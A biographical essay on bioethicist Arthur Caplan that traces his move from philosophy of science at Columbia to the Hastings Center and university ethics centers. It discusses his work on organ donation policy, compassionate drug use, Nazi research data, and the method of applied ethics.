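# Arthur Caplan: from philosophy of science at Columbia to medical ethics at NYU

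## From philosophy of science to bioethics: Columbia and the Hastings Center, 1971 to 1987

Arthur L. Caplan (born 1950) is an American bioethicist. Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, health policy and the life sciences, such as who should get a scarce kidney or when doctors may stop treating a dying patient. Caplan trained in the philosophy of science, the study of what scientific theories, explanations and evidence are and how they work. He then spent about ten years at the Hastings Center, an independent bioethics research institute in New York State, and later directed ethics centers at three universities. According to his NYU Langone faculty page, *Arthur L. Caplan*, he has written or edited 35 books and published more than 880 papers.

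His main posts:

- 1975–1976: staff associate, Hastings Center
- 1977–1984: associate for the humanities, Hastings Center, with teaching posts at Columbia University's medical campus until 1981
- 1985–1987: associate director, Hastings Center
- 1987–1994: director, Center for Biomedical Ethics, University of Minnesota
- 1994–2012: founding director, Center for Bioethics, University of Pennsylvania
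- from 2012: founding head of the medical ethics division, New York University (NYU) School of Medicine

Caplan is now professor emeritus at NYU, according to the author's note on his essay *Ask Your Doctor. What Doctor?*, which the Hastings Center published on December 4, 2026. He is also emeritus at the University of Pennsylvania, according to its faculty page, *Arthur L. Caplan*.

Nearly everything on record about Caplan's path into bioethics comes from Caplan. The sociologist Renée Fox (1999) drew on interviews with him for *Honoring Arthur L. Caplan*, which she wrote as a fellow of the center he directed. Caplan told the story himself in *It Is Hard to Get There without a Guide* (2014) and in interviews. These accounts are consistent about which people mattered but differ on dates, numbers and the order of events. The CV that accompanies Fox's essay is a useful check because it dates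 most of his posts to the month.

### What bioethics was in the 1970s

Caplan finished college in 1971, when bioethics had almost no institutions. New machines could keep people alive who would once have died, but hospitals often didn't have enough machines for all the patients who needed them. *My Academic Engagement With Engineering Ethics* recounts that doctors and nurses began to ask philosophers for help with these choices. In 1972 the public learned of the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to observe the disease. Congress set up a national commission on research with human subjects, and philosophers played leading roles in drafting its Belmont Report.

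The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin had founded the Hastings Center in 1969 under the name Institute of Society, Ethics and the Life Sciences. Its early mission statement, which Fox quotes, listed organ transplantation, human experimentation, prenatal diagnosis, the prolonging of life and the control of behavior as advances that needed "ethical insight" to match the science. The institute would do research on these questions, press universities and professional schools to teach ethics, and educate the public. Much of the research was done in group projects, and Caplan joined one on genetic testing and screening.

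### Training at Columbia

Caplan had entered Brandeis University, outside Boston, as a premedical student. Fox gives his major as biology, but Caplan gives it as philosophy in his memoir. At Columbia he earned a master's degree in 1973, an M.Phil. in 1975 and a Ph.D. in 1979.

Ernest Nagel and Sidney Morgenbesser supervised Caplan's dissertation. Nagel was among the best-known philosophers of science in the country, and Caplan was drawn to the unusual breadth of his course, which covered biology and the social sciences as well as physics. The philosopher Philip Kitcher recalls in *In Mendel's mirror* that in the early 1970s philosophy of science "clearly meant philosophy of physical science" and that his teachers tolerated ignorance of biology. Caplan became Nagel's last graduate student and teaching assistant. He also worked with Walter Bock, an evolutionary biologist at Columbia, who introduced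 him to the disputes among scientists trying to combine Darwin's theory with genetics.

Caplan wrote his dissertation, "Philosophical Issues Concerning the Synthetic Theory of Evolution," on those disputes. Biologists developed the synthetic theory between about 1920 and 1950 by combining natural selection with Mendel's laws of inheritance. In this theory, a population evolves when the frequencies of its gene variants change from one generation to the next. Mutation supplies new variants, while selection, migration and chance make them more or less common. In the baseline case of random mating, two variants of a gene with frequencies p and q, where p + q = 1, form the three possible pairs in the proportions p², 2pq and q², and the frequencies stay the same until something disturbs them.

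Philosophers found two things odd about this. The baseline looks more like a theorem than a law of nature, since it follows from Mendel's rules and the arithmetic of probability. The central claim about selection can also look empty, because if "the fittest" means the organisms that leave the most offspring, then the survival of the fittest is true by definition and no observation could count against it. Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it, wrote in 1974 that natural selection failed this test, though he never doubted that species had evolved. He withdrew the charge in 1978. The usual reply, which philosophers were developing in the same years, is to define fitness as an organism's tendency to leave offspring given its traits and surroundings. Under this definition, the fittest organisms may not actually leave the most offspring, so the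 claim can turn out false.

Caplan's thesis, as he describes it, argued that evolutionary theory was scientific and creationism was not. A related paper, *Testability, disreputability, and the structure of the modern synthetic theory of evolution* (Caplan, 1978), appeared in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*. In 1981, when he was already working mostly on other subjects, he published a short piece on Popper's philosophy in *Nature*.

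### Into the hospital

Caplan's move toward bioethics began with a lecture he gave in Nagel's place. Nagel had his assistants teach some of his classes and criticized their teaching afterward. Bernard Schoenberg, a psychoanalyst at Columbia's medical school who worked on death and dying, came to hear Nagel one day and instead heard Caplan lecture on "Is Evolution Progress?" According to Fox, Schoenberg then invited him to teach first-year medical students a six-week course on ethical issues in medicine.

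Caplan started the course with Socrates and Aristotle and ended with John Stuart Mill. In Fox's version, attendance fell from 200 to no more than 20. In the memoir, Caplan answered a job advertisement in 1975, and attendance fell from about 100 to fewer than six. Fox's version fits better with Caplan's CV, which dates his first teaching post at a medical center to September 1974, a few months after he assisted Nagel in a course on the philosophy of biology. Nobody disputes that the course failed because Caplan knew no medicine and had taught it as a philosophy course.

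Schoenberg's remedy was to put him in the hospital. Caplan observed dialysis, rehabilitation, newborn care and neurology, and took some medical school courses as a special student, for a year by Fox's account and 18 months by his own. He saw doctors decide to let disabled infants die and ration dialysis machines. He told Pallarito, in *Art Caplan*, that he also saw a "screaming fight" between two Columbia physicians over whether a test-tube baby experiment could go ahead. The rehabilitation ward interested him most. It had no dramatic machines and few cures, but the staff constantly judged patients' character, and those judgments influenced who got treatment and who went home. Caplan had been a patient in such a place as a child, and he traces his concern with truth-telling to that stay, on a Boston polio ward where the doctors said that children who had died had gone home.

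When he taught the course again he built it around cases from the wards, and this time it worked.

In 2017 Caplan gave a different order of events. He told Hiller and Bloom, in *Interview with Arthur Caplan*, that he had briefly attended Columbia's medical school, noticed ethical problems nobody would discuss, and asked the philosophy department for a master's degree in ethics. The department told him it took only doctoral students and had no interest in "the ethics of plumbers," meaning doctors. Pallarito instead describes a philosophy student who went on to study medicine for two years and gave it up. Caplan's CV makes it unlikely that medical school came first. He graduated from Brandeis in 1971, had his master's by 1973 and was teaching introductory philosophy that autumn, a year before his first post on the medical campus. The 2017 version probably moves his time as a special student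 to the beginning. The remark about plumbers may be genuine, since it matches what one of his supervisors said a few years later.

Schoenberg paid for, or at least approved, Caplan's trip to a conference on genetics and ethics in Boston. On the flight home, Caplan happened to sit next to Callahan, whose talk he had missed, and Callahan invited him to stay in touch. Caplan visited the institute, which was then in a former dental office, and left with a job helping anyone who needed help. He told Fox he was the "gopher, Xerox, reference person."

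Fox dates both the flight and the job to 1977, but her appendix lists a staff post at Hastings from September 1975 and a fellowship there for 1976–1977. The dates would be consistent if the flight took place in 1975 and Caplan moved into a lasting position in 1977.

### Morgenbesser's objection

When Caplan received his doctorate in 1979, several philosophy departments offered him jobs. He asked his supervisors whether to turn them down and stay at Hastings. Nagel disliked the idea at first but then accepted it. He had already told Caplan to think about what to do with a personality so outgoing "for someone in philosophy." Morgenbesser objected vehemently that Caplan was throwing away a promising career for bioethics, "whatever that is," wasting his ability and betraying philosophy. He never changed his mind, though he later admired Caplan's work as a public intellectual.

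The charge had some merit. Philosophy of biology was about to grow into a large and respected field, and Caplan was leaving it when he already had a thesis on its central theory and a paper in a good journal. His reply is spread across several sources. He told Nagel that the wards offered "a nice merger of science and philosophy," so he saw himself as still using his training. In 1980 he published an essay titled "Does Philosophy Belong in Philosophy Departments?" In the memoir he says that he belonged in a medical school because the real problems were there and doctors could directly use a friendly outsider's comments. None of this would have satisfied Morgenbesser, who was asking whether the new work was philosophy at all. Caplan's papers on method, discussed below, come closer to an answer.

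Life at Hastings suited him. The staff soon moved to an old estate once owned by Billie Burke, the actress who played the good witch in *The Wizard of Oz*, and talked together when they arrived in the morning, when the mail came at noon, and over lunch and tea. Callahan edited everything Caplan wrote, including memos, and Gaylin gave him a model for dealing with the press. Caplan ran workshops on teaching ethics and began working on questions about animal experimentation, the care of severely ill newborns, and artificial organs. In January 1985 he became associate director. The World Science Festival's biographical note, *Arthur Caplan*, gives the date as 1984, but his CV is probably right, and it lists him in his previous post until December of that year.

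### Two early books

*The Sociobiology Debate* (1978), a collection of readings that Caplan edited, came directly out of his thesis work. Sociobiology is the study of social behavior as a product of natural selection. Its great puzzle was altruism, especially in creatures such as worker ants, which help others breed and leave no young of their own. One solution is to count copies of genes instead of offspring. A gene for helping can spread if rB > C, where r is how closely the two animals are related, B is the number of offspring the recipient gains, and C is the number the helper loses. Another solution is reciprocal altruism, in which unrelated animals trade favors over time.

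The controversy began when the biologist E. O. Wilson and others extended such explanations to human beings. Critics objected that the evidence was thin and that talk of genes for social behavior made existing inequalities look natural. There was also a logical gap, since even a correct account of how a behavior evolved does not make the behavior right. Caplan recalls that his advisers did not care much about the public fight, but he did. He put the thesis aside to make the book, which covered the ethical and scientific issues together and was still in print twenty years later.

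*Concepts of Health and Disease* (1981), which Caplan edited with colleagues, is about what medicine is for. The philosopher Christopher Boorse had proposed that disease is a matter of biological fact, meaning that an organ or process works less well than is typical for the species. Opponents, including the philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt, replied that calling a condition a disease always includes a judgment that it is bad to have. They could cite nineteenth-century doctors who treated masturbation as a disease. The label matters in practice because it helps determine what insurers pay for and whom doctors may treat. The dispute also depends on what counts as an organ's normal function, which is a question in the philosophy of biology. Caplan told Hiller and Bloom that he still writes on the subject and that nobody ever asks him about it.

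### Is applied ethics a matter of applying theories?

Between 1980 and 1983 Caplan published four papers on what a philosopher in a hospital can claim to know, including "Ethical Engineers Need Not Apply" and "Mechanics on Duty." In *The Theory and Practice of Applied Ethics*, Barry Hoffmaster (1991) credits Caplan with the term "engineering model" for the view he was attacking.

In this model, moral theory supplies a general principle, for example that a scarce treatment should go where it will do the most good. Doctors supply the facts, such as that dialysis would give one patient ten more years and another patient two. The philosopher then deduces the answer from the principle and the facts. Moral expertise, on this view, is the technical skill of knowing the theories and reasoning without mistakes.

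Caplan objected to the technical picture of what applied ethicists do, not to applied ethics itself. Caplan (1982) opens *Mechanics on Duty* by joking that the field must be growing up, since it had begun to attract debunkers. Forty years later, Ryan Felder and David Magnus restated the core of his objection in *A Rejection of "Applied Ethics"* (2022). They write that theories are not "applied" in any straightforward sense in science or in ethics, and they credit Caplan with having made the case well. In evolutionary theory, for example, a biologist cannot use the proportions p², 2pq and q² to learn about a real population of moths without first deciding which variants matter, what counts as the population and how to measure survival. Those decisions are most of the work, and the theory does not determine them.

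Felder and Magnus sat on committees that allocated scarce vaccines and drugs during the COVID-19 pandemic, with instructions to apply theories of justice. Every attempt took them so far from the theory that they felt they were offering only "a morally-flavored answer." They also argue that tools such as the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm a person intends from harm the person only foresees, are too complicated for a ward if they are subtle enough to survive philosophers' criticism, and don't require a philosopher if they are simple enough to use there. Their account is firsthand, but Magnus is hardly neutral, since he edited a book with Caplan in 2002.

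Another weakness of the engineering model, evident on the rehabilitation ward, is its assumption that moral problems have already been identified. Caplan had watched staff describe a severely brain-injured man, whose marriage was falling apart, as "poorly motivated." In the chart, that reads as a clinical fact. Nobody would have sent it to an ethicist, and an ethicist who left the facts to the doctors would never have questioned it. Caplan later described the bioethicist as a "moral diagnostician," according to Bioethics Today's *Bioethics Needs More Than Number Crunchers, says Caplan*. The term fits this case well because someone had to notice the moral problem before anyone could solve it.

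It is harder to say how many people ever held the engineering model. Hoffmaster finds it in the early editions of *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, but notes that they were already moving away from it. He also quotes John Arras, who described a rival method, casuistry, that works upward from particular cases. Today most philosophers in bioethics avoid applying high theory directly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*. Caplan's view prevailed, though by that account few people may ever have held the opposing one.

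The best evidence that theory can help comes from a 1983 report that philosophers drafted for a presidential commission. Doctors had long relied on a distinction between acting and omitting to act, by which removing a feeding tube was killing but never inserting one was letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the report showed that this distinction was vague and morally irrelevant, and that what mattered was the effect on the patient's well-being. Caplan's CV lists the commission among the bodies he advised. The philosophy in the report was fairly traditional, and it was useful. But the philosophers analyzed the terms in which doctors had framed the question rather than deducing a verdict from a theory, which made their work much closer to diagnosis than to engineering.

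Caplan's criticism also does not rule out a more modest defense of theory. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Kian Mintz-Woo (2025) argues that philosophers can set out the advantages and disadvantages of competing positions, so that people make better-informed choices even when they still disagree. This does not require a single correct theory or a deduction from it.

A medical diagnostician relies on an established science of disease, but if Caplan's moral diagnostician has no theory to apply, it is unclear what entitles him to call something a moral disorder. Caplan later answered that the diagnostician should know the areas of consensus that medical ethics has reached over its history. That gives him a basis for judgment where consensus exists, but a consensus can be wrong. The doctors who said that dead children had gone home were following the consensus of their day.

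Since his time on the dialysis unit, Caplan had wondered why hospitals had so few kidneys to transplant. He concluded that staff often did not ask families to donate, and in 1984 he proposed a law requiring them to ask.

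## Changing the rules on organs and unapproved drugs

### Required request

Under the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act of 1968, which every US state had adopted in some version by 1972, anyone could sign a donor card, and the card alone was legally enough to permit donation. Hospitals hardly ever relied on one. Caplan, Siminoff and colleagues wrote in *Increasing Organ and Tissue Donation*, around 1991, that most of the agencies that collect organs from hospitals would not proceed without the family's consent, because staff misunderstood the law and feared bad publicity. Caplan informally polled agency and tissue bank staff in 1984 and 1985 and found no case in which anyone had taken an organ based on a card alone.

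So the decision fell to the family, but nobody had to ask them. Many hospitals had assigned no one to ask, and doctors and nurses were afraid of upsetting grieving relatives. In a conference talk, *Organ Procurement: It's Not in the Cards*, Caplan (1984) called the existing system inadequate. He proposed "required request," which would require hospital staff to tell the next of kin of every potential donor about transplantation and ask them to donate. Families could still refuse. Other reformers had wanted to take organs without asking, or to pay for them. Both ideas had failed because they broke with the principles behind American law, that donation should be a free choice and a gift. Caplan's proposal kept those principles and restricted only doctors' and nurses' freedom not to raise the subject.

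Caplan told Hiller and Bloom that he wrote the bill and got it through the New York legislature. New York and Oregon passed their laws in 1985, and by 1988, 44 states and the District of Columbia had one. A little over half of these laws were "strong," requiring staff to record on the death certificate that they had asked the family and what the family answered. The "weak" ones only required hospitals to have a procedure for informing families. Congress chose the weak version in 1986, and from March 1988 hospitals needed such a procedure to receive Medicare payments. The commission that accredits hospitals soon added the same condition. The idea became a national rule three and a half years after the conference talk.

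The results were disappointing. Caplan and a colleague surveyed the first ten states to pass laws. Most reported at least 20 percent more donors of corneas, skin and bone, but organ donation rose in only four states, by 10 to 20 percent, and stayed level or fell in the other six. Caplan and colleagues also collected figures from individual states:

| State | After the law |
|---|---|
| New York | In 1986, heart donations up 94%, livers 96%, kidneys 23% |
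| Ohio | Organ donation up nearly 50% in six months, then flat until the state enforced the law in 1989 |
| Tennessee | Referrals of donors up for a year, then back to the old level |
| New Jersey | Many more referrals, fewer families consenting, no significant change in organs |
| Minnesota | A rapid rise in corneas and skin, almost no effect on organs |

New York's kidney figure is probably a better guide than the heart and liver figures. Surgeons already took kidneys from most donors, while heart and liver transplantation was growing quickly for other reasons.

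Nationally, 3,290 people became organ donors after death in 1984, or about 14 per million Americans. Around 1990 the rate was 16 per million. Required request may not have caused even that small increase, because seat-belt laws, the AIDS epidemic and the reorganization of the procurement agencies were affecting donor numbers at the same time. The waiting list grew much faster, from 13,396 names at the end of 1987 to 22,008 at the end of 1990. The Institute of Medicine's *Non-Heart-Beating Organ Transplantation* (1997) counted 23,214 deaths on the list over nine years, 4,083 of them in 1996.

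Caplan at first blamed the hospitals. Around 1991, he and his colleagues thought hospitals' poor compliance was probably the critical factor. Donation in Ohio jumped once the health department started enforcing the law, which supported their view. Fox writes that a study by Caplan and colleagues traced the weak results to "resistance by physicians." Her note cites his article *Professional Arrogance and Public Misunderstanding* (1988), published when none of the laws was much more than three years old.

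A larger study in 1995, *Public policy governing organ and tissue procurement in the United States*, pointed to families' refusals instead. Siminoff, Arnold, Caplan and colleagues reviewed all 10,681 deaths over 20 months at 23 hospitals in two metropolitan areas. They chose 841 cases in which the patient could have donated and interviewed 1,809 staff who had cared for those patients. Staff had approached 73 percent of the families, and 86.6 percent where the patient could have given organs. But only 46.5 percent of families agreed to donate organs, 34.5 percent tissues and 23.5 percent corneas. In opinion polls, between half and three-quarters of Americans had said they would want to donate their own organs.

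By these figures, even if the law had led staff to ask every family of a possible organ donor, and families had agreed at the same rate, the number of organ donors would have risen by only about 15 percent (1 ÷ 0.866 ≈ 1.15). Some physicians were still reluctant to ask, and families were less likely to be asked if an internist was treating the patient. Staff also reported their own conduct in the study, and may have made it look better than it was. Even so, families' refusal was by then a bigger obstacle than staff's failure to ask.

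How staff asked also mattered, and a law that only required them to ask could do little about that. In a retrospective University of Kentucky study, 53 of 93 families agreed to donation when they had clearly understood that their relative was dead before anyone mentioned it. When staff gave the news and made the request together, 11 of 62 agreed. Medicare changed its rule in 1998 to require hospitals to report every death to the procurement agency and to let only agency staff or people with approved training approach the family.

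### Presumed consent

An obvious response to frequent refusals by families is presumed consent, or opt-out, in which people count as donors unless they have objected. Caplan long believed that it would produce more organs, but by 2017 he doubted it. He told Hiller and Bloom that doctors still ask the family when someone dies, and that families behave the same way under either system. Much the same had happened with donor cards in the United States, where hospitals kept asking families after the law had made a signature sufficient.

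The 1991 paper already contained grounds for doubt. After France adopted presumed consent in 1976, kidney donation rose slightly, but surgeons mostly used the extra kidneys to replace those from living donors, so the number of transplants did not rise. Austria reaffirmed a similar policy in 1988. Its kidney supply rose significantly the next year, but its organ supply fell significantly in 1990.

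Caplan does not oppose presumed consent, but he now thinks it would be better to enlarge the pool of possible donors, perhaps by moving dying patients to intensive care and putting them on machines. He said that neither presumed consent nor a market would matter much without a larger pool. This seems too strong, because in 1991 he cited a study of one large eastern state that estimated 38 to 55 possible donors per million people, when the country was getting 16 per million. More consent from families would have made a large difference. The evidence supports a narrower doubt that changing the legal default would lead more families to consent.

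### Sharing organs, and the ban on selling them

In the early 1980s, a transplant center with an organ it couldn't use might privately phone another center, sometimes one abroad, to offer it. Caplan recalls that some hospitals threw organs away rather than give them to a competitor. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 banned the sale of organs, funded procurement agencies and required a national network to match organs with patients. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a private nonprofit, won the contract to run the network.

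Every patient waiting for an organ went on the UNOS computer list. When an organ became available, the computer ranked candidates by points, and the highest-ranked candidate received it. Around 1990 the points gave more weight to need and urgency than to how well a patient was likely to do after the transplant. Most organs stayed in the area where the donor had died, because the rules let centers keep almost all the organs they retrieved. A 1986 law required transplant hospitals to follow the transplant network's rules if they wanted Medicare money. UNOS ran the network alone until Congress opened the work to several contractors in 2023.

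Caplan told Hiller and Bloom that he "hooked up with Al Gore," then a congressman from Tennessee, worked out UNOS with Gore's staff and "built the system" that distributes organs. The ASCO Post's *Johnson & Johnson Creates Independent Bioethics Panel to Evaluate Compassionate Drug Use Requests* calls him a cofounder of UNOS.

Caplan did have a connection to Gore. GovInfo's Congressional Record index *GORE, ALBERT, JR. (a Representative from Tennessee)* lists under Gore's name for September 1983 a *Los Angeles Times* article against a cash market in organs by "Arthur Kaplan," almost certainly Caplan misspelled. But that article was about the ban on sales, not the distribution of organs. Also, a group of transplant hospitals in the Southeast had already started a computer matching system called UNOS in 1977, and it became a separate organization in 1984, before the Act passed. Caplan may well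 have advised on the legislation and the early rules, but "built" overstates what he and Gore's staff did.

His opposition to organ sales later led him to work on international law. In 2009 the Council of Europe and the United Nations published a joint study of organ trafficking that he led with European colleagues, including officials of Spain's national transplant organization. They distinguished two crimes that people often confused, trafficking in people for their organs and trafficking in the organs themselves. Treaties on human trafficking already covered the first, in which traffickers recruit or coerce a person in order to remove an organ. No treaty defined the second, in which the organ is the illegal merchandise, even if nobody coerced the seller. They recommended a new treaty to fill this gap, based on a ban on profiting from the human body. They also acknowledged that there was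 little reliable data on the size of the trade. The Council of Europe opened a convention against organ trafficking for signature in 2015, and it took effect in 2018.

Caplan also edited two collections of readings on these disputes, *The Ethics of Organ Transplants* (1999), with Daniel Coelho, and *Replacement Parts* (2015), with James McCartney and Daniel Reid.

### Who gets an unapproved drug

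In 2014 Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old in a Memphis hospital, was dying of a viral infection. When Chimerix, a small company, declined to provide the experimental drug his doctors wanted, his mother turned to Facebook. Scientific American's *Leading Bioethics Expert to Guide J&J on Who Gets Its Experimental Drugs* recounts that strangers bombarded the company, some executives received threats, and within a week Chimerix had found him a place in a new trial. He recovered from the infection but died two years later.

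Compassionate use means giving a seriously ill patient an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to agree, but it approves about 99 percent of requests, so in practice the company decides. The agency received 1,262 requests in 2015, nearly 25 percent more than in 2010, according to Asher Mullard's 2016 interview with Caplan in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. Most companies decided case by case, and a phone call from a senator or a photogenic child as the patient could change their decision.

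Many states responded with "right to try" laws, which let terminally ill patients request unapproved drugs directly from the manufacturer. Caplan told The ASCO Post that such laws "create false hope," because they don't oblige a company to supply anything. In August 2014 he and Kenneth Moch, who had run Chimerix during the Hardy campaign, proposed an independent national board to review requests. Nobody created one, but Johnson & Johnson asked Caplan's division at NYU to set up a panel for its own drugs. The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee, or CompAC, started work in May 2015. It first reviewed requests for daratumumab, a treatment for the bone marrow cancer multiple myeloma. Janssen, Johnson & Johnson's pharmaceutical arm, had very little of the drug to spare outside its trials.

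A request went through these steps:

1. The patient's doctor sent Janssen a standard form.
2. Janssen's medical staff screened it. They turned away patients who had approved treatments left to try, could join a trial or faced unacceptable risks.
3. The panel received the remaining requests without the patient's name, sex, race or country.
4. Members discussed the cases in a weekly teleconference. Three of them, chosen to represent medicine, ethics and patients, then voted to approve, decline or ask for more information. Nobody learned who would vote until the day before, which made lobbying difficult.
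5. The panel sent Janssen a recommendation within five business days, and Janssen made the final decision.

The voters considered whether the drug was likely to harm the patient, whether there was evidence it would help, and whether the patient was strong enough to benefit for a reasonable time. They could use other facts only to break ties. If one dose remained for two equally suitable patients aged 43 and 85, the younger would get it, but age would not count if the patients were 54 and 56. To break a tie, the panel could also favor someone who was the sole support of dependents, had taken part in a trial, or had been ill without relief for a long time. In the weeks when the drug was scarcest, the panel sometimes turned down a weak candidate and saved the dose in case a stronger candidate applied the next week.

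In the first six months, the panel reviewed 76 requests and recommended 60, and Janssen granted 62, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pharma firm pioneers bioethics model to get experimental drug to myeloma patients*. The two extra approvals came after doctors supplied more information. Over the full 19 months, Janssen received 324 requests and excluded 144, according to Johnson & Johnson's *The Compassionate Use Advisory Committee*. The panel reviewed the remaining 180 and recommended 163, and Janssen approved 165. By subtraction, the panel recommended all but one of the 104 requests it reviewed after the first six months. The FDA had approved the drug for sale in November 2015 and supplies had improved, so the panel had little need to ration it for most of the pilot.

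### Was the panel fair?

CompAC had also considered a lottery and first come, first served. A lottery would have ignored how much each patient stood to gain, and first come, first served would have favored patients whose doctors knew about new drugs, according to BMJ's *A Novel Approach to Compassionate Use Allocation* (2018). Removing patients' names kept the senator's phone call from influencing the decision. The ethicist Charles Debrovner thought removing names went too far, and asked whether someone like Stephen Hawking shouldn't have priority for the good of humanity, Weintraub reports in *Novel system to get dying patients an experimental cancer drug raises hopes* (2016). Caplan disagreed. Members also remembered the Seattle committee that had rationed dialysis in the early 1960s, partly by judging patients' social worth. That committee had caused a public outcry when a journalist described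 its work.

The panel's objection to first come, first served also applied, to some extent, to how requests reached it. After voting, members looked at the identifying details and found that a few doctors had sent most of the requests and that the number of requests varied widely between countries. The form was in English, and many specialists may not have known about the program. CompAC could treat patients equally only if their doctors applied. It also never learned whether it had chosen well, because Janssen could tell it only how many doctors had asked for more of the drug.

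### The objection to company money

Critics questioned the panel's independence because a drug company paid for it. Caplan had faced the same question about industry money at his center at Penn. Klugman, in *Cost of Compassionate Use is Simply Too High*, called CompAC a "noble attempt" but pointed out that Johnson & Johnson was paying NYU and could ignore the panel's advice. He objected more to compassionate use itself, which he thought exposed desperate patients to unknown harms and could delay a drug that many others needed. The panel partly addressed the concern about delay by taking only patients who couldn't join a trial. David Kroll, in a *Forbes* article that PharmaLive reposted as *J&J/Janssen 'Right To Try' Bioethics Board To Level Compassionate Use Playing Field*, asked whether NYU could be free of conflicts if its doctors were running trials of other Janssen drugs.

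Caplan replied that he answered to the medical school, which received the company's money and hired the panel. "There's not a firewall but at least there's a fence around it," he told Scientific American. He had no vote and took no pay, though some panel members were paid. If Janssen rejected a recommendation, it had to explain why in writing. Members may publish freely about the work, according to NYU Langone Health's *Section of Medical Ethics Compassionate Use Advisory Committee*.

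None of this answers Kroll's question about the medical school. Janssen's record of following the panel's advice doesn't settle it either, since the panel mostly recommended what the company had already offered to do. A more specific worry is that Janssen screened the pilot's requests before the panel saw them. Its staff excluded 144, and the panel declined 17 of the rest. Many of the exclusions were routine, including 56 patients who could get this drug or another treatment some other way. But 62 were judgments that the risks outweighed the benefits or that the balance was unknown, and outside advice would have been most useful on those.

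The favorable assessments come largely from people involved in the program. MacCracken, Kearns and Caplan report in *A Pioneering Industry-Academia Collaboration Celebrates 10 Years* (2025) that an outside firm judged the pilot a success, but they neither name the firm nor describe its methods. MacCracken works for Johnson & Johnson. They also report that CompAC now has separate panels for different kinds of disease and reviews the company's access plan for each new drug, so it can influence the screening criteria before any patient applies. Johnson & Johnson decides most individual requests itself and sends CompAC only the unusual ones.

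## Building centers at Minnesota, Pennsylvania and New York University, 1987 to 2025

In June 1987 Caplan left the Hastings Center, where he had commented on hospitals from outside, and from then on he worked for universities that ran them. He became the first director of the Center for Biomedical Ethics at the University of Minnesota. He was also a professor of philosophy and of surgery, the second an unusual title for someone without a medical degree. Minnesota's surgeons ran a nationally known transplant program, and Fox writes that Caplan's work on organs made him especially welcome there. At Minnesota he studied second transplants, organs from animals, fetal tissue and payments to donors' families.

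### Everyday choices in nursing homes

Caplan and Rosalie Kane, a Minnesota colleague in social work and public health, edited *Everyday Ethics* (1990), on nursing homes, and a companion volume on home care (1993). Both books covered what he called the "ethics of the mundane." One question was whether staff should give Mr. X a bath. The answer depends partly on whether a bath is medical treatment, which Mr. X could refuse as he could refuse surgery, or housekeeping, in which case the home will probably wash him on the same day as everyone else.

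Kane, Caplan and colleagues later interviewed 135 residents and 134 nursing assistants in five states. Residents wanted a say in when they went to bed, who shared their room, and when they could use the telephone or go out, but neither they nor the assistants thought they had much. Caplan told Hiller and Bloom that nursing homes and rehabilitation still get too little attention because they lack drama.

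### *When Medicine Went Mad*

In 1989 Caplan organized a conference in Minneapolis on what the Holocaust means for bioethics, which led to the book *When Medicine Went Mad* (1992). Its central question was whether scientists may use data from Nazi experiments on prisoners.

The main test case was hypothermia. At Dachau in 1942 and 1943, Sigmund Rascher and other doctors put about 300 prisoners in tanks of ice water to learn how long German airmen could survive in a cold sea and how best to revive them. Between 80 and 90 died. The doctors recorded the body temperatures at which prisoners died and concluded that a hot bath was the best way to rewarm survivors. Robert Pozos, who ran a hypothermia laboratory at the university's Duluth campus, wanted to use the results. Researchers who cool volunteers have to stop long before the danger point, so nobody could ethically collect data on lethal temperatures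 again.

Supporters of using the data argued that the harm had already been done. Ignoring the results would help none of the victims, while a better treatment might save someone pulled out of a cold lake. Some added that using the data would give the deaths some purpose.

Opponents replied that later scientists would become accomplices after the fact, and that citing the work would encourage others to ignore consent. The second worry is weak for someone like Rascher, whom a journal's refusal would hardly have stopped, but stronger for ordinary researchers who cut corners and need to publish. Opponents also argued that scientists would be using the victims a second time without their consent. This objection is harder to answer, because most of the people who could have given permission are dead.

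The surgeon Robert Berger raised a different objection in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1990. He found that the Dachau records lacked an orderly protocol and basic facts about the prisoners, and that Rascher had a history of fraud. If Berger was right, the moral case for using the data also fails, because worthless data can't save anyone. But his objection applies only to the hypothermia results. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency had dropped Nazi data on the poison gas phosgene from a study after some of its scientists objected on moral grounds.

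In his own chapter, Caplan asked how doctors could have done such things. He rejected the usual answers, that they were mad, incompetent or acting under duress, even though his title suggests the first. At their trial in Nuremberg, the doctors had offered moral reasons: the prisoners were going to die anyway, Germany was fighting a total war, and sacrificing a few people would save many. Caplan thought bioethicists had avoided the subject partly because it was so uncomfortable that the doctors had justified themselves in moral terms. Like the doctors' last reason, the argument for using their data appeals to saving lives, although using old data doesn't kill anyone.

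### The Tuskegee apology

There is little evidence for the claim in some biographical accounts that Caplan secured the first federal apology for the Tuskegee syphilis study from Louis Sullivan, the secretary of health and human services, in 1991. Caplan wrote a newspaper column about the study that June, but Fox's essay, which covers his Minnesota years in some detail, doesn't mention an apology. A committee formed in 1996 to seek one worked on the basis that the government had never publicly apologized, and President Clinton did so in May 1997. Sullivan may have expressed regret in a letter or an interview.

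### The Penn center

Caplan left Minnesota in 1994. The center he had directed there is now called the Center for Bioethics. William Kelley, the dean of the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, wanted to build the country's leading gene therapy program, and Salon's *Bioethics comes of age* (2000) describes hiring Caplan as part of that plan. Caplan told Fox that gene therapy had drawn him to Penn, along with several other attractions, including its historians and sociologists of medicine and its closeness to New York and Washington.

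By about 1999 his new Center for Bioethics had 21 fellows, including philosophers, doctors, nurses and anthropologists. They studied informed consent, transplantation and genetics, along with newer questions such as who can own living things and how the news media shape medical ethics. The center designed the medical school's ethics curriculum, offered undergraduates a concentration in bioethics and ran a master's program, mainly for people in mid-career. One news analysis valued the center's media exposure in 1997 at three million dollars, though that figure doesn't measure whether the coverage changed anyone's mind.

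Caplan had doubts about the kind of work the center did. Fox writes that he wondered whether bioethics could take "such an empirical twist" and still be philosophy that tells people what they ought to do. Morgenbesser had asked him a stronger version of this question in 1979.

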